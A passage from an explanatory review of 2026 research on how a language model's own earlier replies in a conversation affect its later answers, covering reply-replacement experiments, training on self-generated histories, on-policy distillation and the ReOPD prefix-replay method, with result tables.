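Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, did this with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still scored lower on sharded tasks, by 14 to 22 points out of 100. The researchers then replaced every reply except the last in the finished conversations with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the last reply again.

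Deleting the earlier replies raised the average score by only 2.7 points, from 55.0 to 57.7, which is about a seventh of the average loss from sharding (about 19 points). The effect varied widely across tasks and models. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that call for commands to other software but fell by 13 points on programming tasks, where an earlier draft of the code is presumably useful. For one model, DeepSeek V3.2, scores fell by 15 points.

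To check whether a shorter context alone explained the gain, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. On the 264 conversations in this test, the short replacements raised the score by 6.9 points and the long ones by 6.8, so the gain came from removing the content of the original replies.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when given the complete task. In 64 percent of them, at least one replacement raised the score. This figure probably overstates the influence of single replies. The researchers had selected conversations that went badly, so some would have gone better on a second attempt anyway, and each conversation had about six chances to improve. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result all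 three times.

Real conversations depend less on the assistant's earlier replies than the sharded tasks do. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer later user messages from real chats with AI assistants, given varying amounts of the history. GPT-5 judged the answers. They were often better when the models saw one-sentence summaries of the earlier replies instead of the full text. Quality fell only modestly when the earlier replies were removed entirely, partly because 36 percent of the later messages made sense on their own.

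An automated check found that about 14 percent of GPT-5.2's replies wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply. In one example, a user who had received code for one method of plotting data asked for another method, and the new code kept a setting from the old one. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the error disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. That result was nearly guaranteed, since a model can't carry over a setting that is no longer in its context, but it rules out length as the cause.

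Most of this harm comes from mistakes and outdated content in the earlier replies. The model's unfamiliarity with its own text, which causes exposure bias in the strict sense, has no clear role, and a mistaken reply written by a person might do as much harm.

### Training after the model's own replies

Gao and colleagues came closer to testing the mismatch itself. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write the last reply of a dialogue. In one version, the earlier turns came from a dataset. In the other, the model being trained wrote all the earlier replies, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the user. Each trained model then held a five-turn conversation with the same simulated user, and GPT-4 compared its replies with those of the model before this training.

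| Training algorithm | Win rate at turn 1, stored history | Turn 1, own history | Turn 5, stored history | Turn 5, own history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 48.4 | 46.2 | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| DPO | 56.2 | 56.8 | 48.8 | 52.4 |
| REBEL | 60.0 | 55.2 | 48.4 | 57.8 |

Training on the policy's own history brought no consistent benefit at the first turn, where there are no earlier replies to mismatch. By the fifth turn, policies trained this way were ahead with all three algorithms. With 500 dialogues, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the agreement between the algorithms is stronger evidence than any single gap. The advantage could come from training on the policies' own replies or from practising with the same simulated user as in the test, since the other policies had seen only the dataset's user messages.

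On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, the user's questions were fixed in advance, whatever the policy replied. Training the last reply after the policy's own earlier replies raised the win rate by only about half a point, from 74.5 to 75.0 with RLOO and from 79.6 to 80.2 with REBEL. The gap was larger when training covered every turn. The researchers' own method, REFUEL, reached 82.8 with the policy's own histories, while a version with stored histories reached 78.6.

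A model can also learn to rely less on its earlier replies. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation with two copies of one model. The student receives a sharded conversation, including the starting model's earlier replies, and writes the final answer. The teacher, a frozen copy, sees the complete task in one message and gives its probabilities for each token of the student's answer. The loss covers only the final answer, because applying it to earlier replies would penalise the student for not knowing facts that the user hadn't yet revealed.

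For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised the score on sharded mathematics problems from 65.9 to 82.5, while the score on complete problems stayed at 90.2. Supervised fine-tuning on the same histories didn't raise the sharded score, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 74.8. Although the training used only mathematics, the average score on the five other kinds of task rose from 36.9 to 49.8. The trained model wrote all its own replies in the test, so the gain transferred to its own conversations.

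In a separate test, Lin and colleagues gave the models complete problems followed by a wrong solution presented as their own. The untrained model's score fell from 90.2 to 33.0, while the trained model's fell only to 89.3. A model that ignored its earlier replies would also pass this test, but it would be less useful for revising a draft. The trained model showed no loss in one small check that required information from an earlier reply.

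Instructions may be a weak substitute for such training. In *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) told a speech model which emotion it had supposedly just heard, then asked it to name the emotion in a recording. Accuracy fell from 72.5 to 30.4 percent. Five of every six labels they supplied were wrong, far more than in normal use, which exaggerates the drop. But seven of the ten prompts told the model to ignore the earlier label, and with every prompt it still adopted at least 59.7 percent of the wrong labels.

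### Replaying stored histories

Having a model write its own history is slow when each turn involves more than text. Agents, for example, write code, run it, read the output and continue. The tools take the user's place, and their responses also depend on what the model did. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReOPD, a method that avoids running the tools during the student's training by reusing the teacher's recorded runs.

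1. Collect complete runs by the teacher, with all its actions and the tools' responses. If the teacher itself learned by reinforcement learning, these runs already exist.
2. Pick a run and a step t in it, with a probability proportional to κᵗ, where κ is 0.6 in the main experiments.
3. Give the student the recorded history up to that step and let it write the next action itself.
4. Apply on-policy distillation to that action, with the reverse loss.
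5. Discard the action without executing it, and pick another step.

The student therefore continues its own tokens within an action, but the earlier actions always come from the teacher, so the method is dataset reset with a teacher in place of the reward.

Liao and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the *prefix trap*. Training the student on its own histories prepares it for its own mistakes, but the teacher's advice may be poor there. They express the conflict as a bound on the gap between the ideal training loss and the actual one. With d for the student's distribution over histories at step t and ρ for the distribution used in training,

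gap ≤ Σₜ ( 2B · TV(d, ρ) + E over histories from ρ [ ε ] ).

B is the largest possible loss at a step, TV is the total variation distance, and ε is the error from using the teacher's probabilities in place of ideal ones. Training on the student's own histories makes the first term zero and can make the second large. Training on the teacher's histories does the opposite. The researchers call this a *two-sided shift* and argue for training on histories that are fairly likely under both models.

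Measuring that likelihood for every history would be noisy, so they use the step number instead. At the first step the history is only the question, and there is no mismatch. After that, the student becomes less and less likely to have taken all the teacher's actions. In a five-step run, κ = 0.6 gives the first step 43 percent of the training and the last step 6 percent. This reduces the time spent on late histories without making them any more like the student's own. The bound also gives little information about late steps, where the distance is close to its maximum of 1.

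The table compares ReOPD with online distillation, in which the student runs the tools and writes its whole history. Each score is an average over either six sets of mathematics problems solved with Python or seven sets of questions that require searching Wikipedia.

| Task | Teacher | Student | Teacher's own score | Online distillation | ReOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 55.5 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
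| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 51.1 | 52.5 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-8B | 62.7 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Search | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 40.4 | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| Search | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 41.0 | 39.1 | 39.0 |

ReOPD matched or beat online distillation without using any tool calls, and each rollout was at least four times as fast. Supervised fine-tuning on the first teacher's recorded runs raised the student's mathematics score only from 45.0 to 46.1. So having the student write the current action mattered much more than who had written the earlier ones.

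Liao and colleagues attribute the gains in mathematics to the teacher being unreliable on the student's histories, and expect larger gains where the teacher is much stronger. But in the table, the strongest teacher gave the smaller gains. ReOPD also puts more weight on early steps than online distillation does, which could explain some of its advantage. In a further test, students trained on histories from models stronger than the teacher did worse than students trained on the teacher's own histories. That fits Liao and colleagues' explanation, but the stronger models' histories may also be less like the student's.

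### What a fixed history leaves out

If two models answer after the same fixed history, any difference in quality comes from their replies, and a researcher can change one earlier turn to see its effect. But a fixed history doesn't show how often a model makes mistakes in its own earlier turns. Suppose two models both solve 80 percent of problems after a sound conversation and 50 percent after one that contains an early wrong answer. If 10 percent of the stored conversations contain such an answer, both models score 77 percent on them. If one model gives an early wrong answer in 40 percent of its own conversations and the other in 10 percent, they score 68 and 77 percent in use.

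Training on only the last reply has the same limitation. In the snowball problem, a model could, before answering, ask whether anything slows Jay down. The question would help once the user answered it, but a stored conversation contains no response to it, so training that grades only the current reply can't reward the question for the information the user would have given.

Replacing the earlier replies in a recorded chat creates another problem, because the user's later messages may refer to text that is gone. Huang and colleagues mostly used the replies stored with the chats, which other models had written. When they gave each model its own earlier replies instead, removing those replies often made no difference to quality. The models' own replies may have been less useful, but the users had also been responding to different ones. Li and colleagues report the same limit in their replays,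 which don't capture what users would have said differently.

A simulated user can react, but only in ways its designers allow. In Laban and colleagues' experiments, the simulated user always ended up revealing everything the task required and rarely went off topic, so the researchers expect real conversations to go worse than their simulations.
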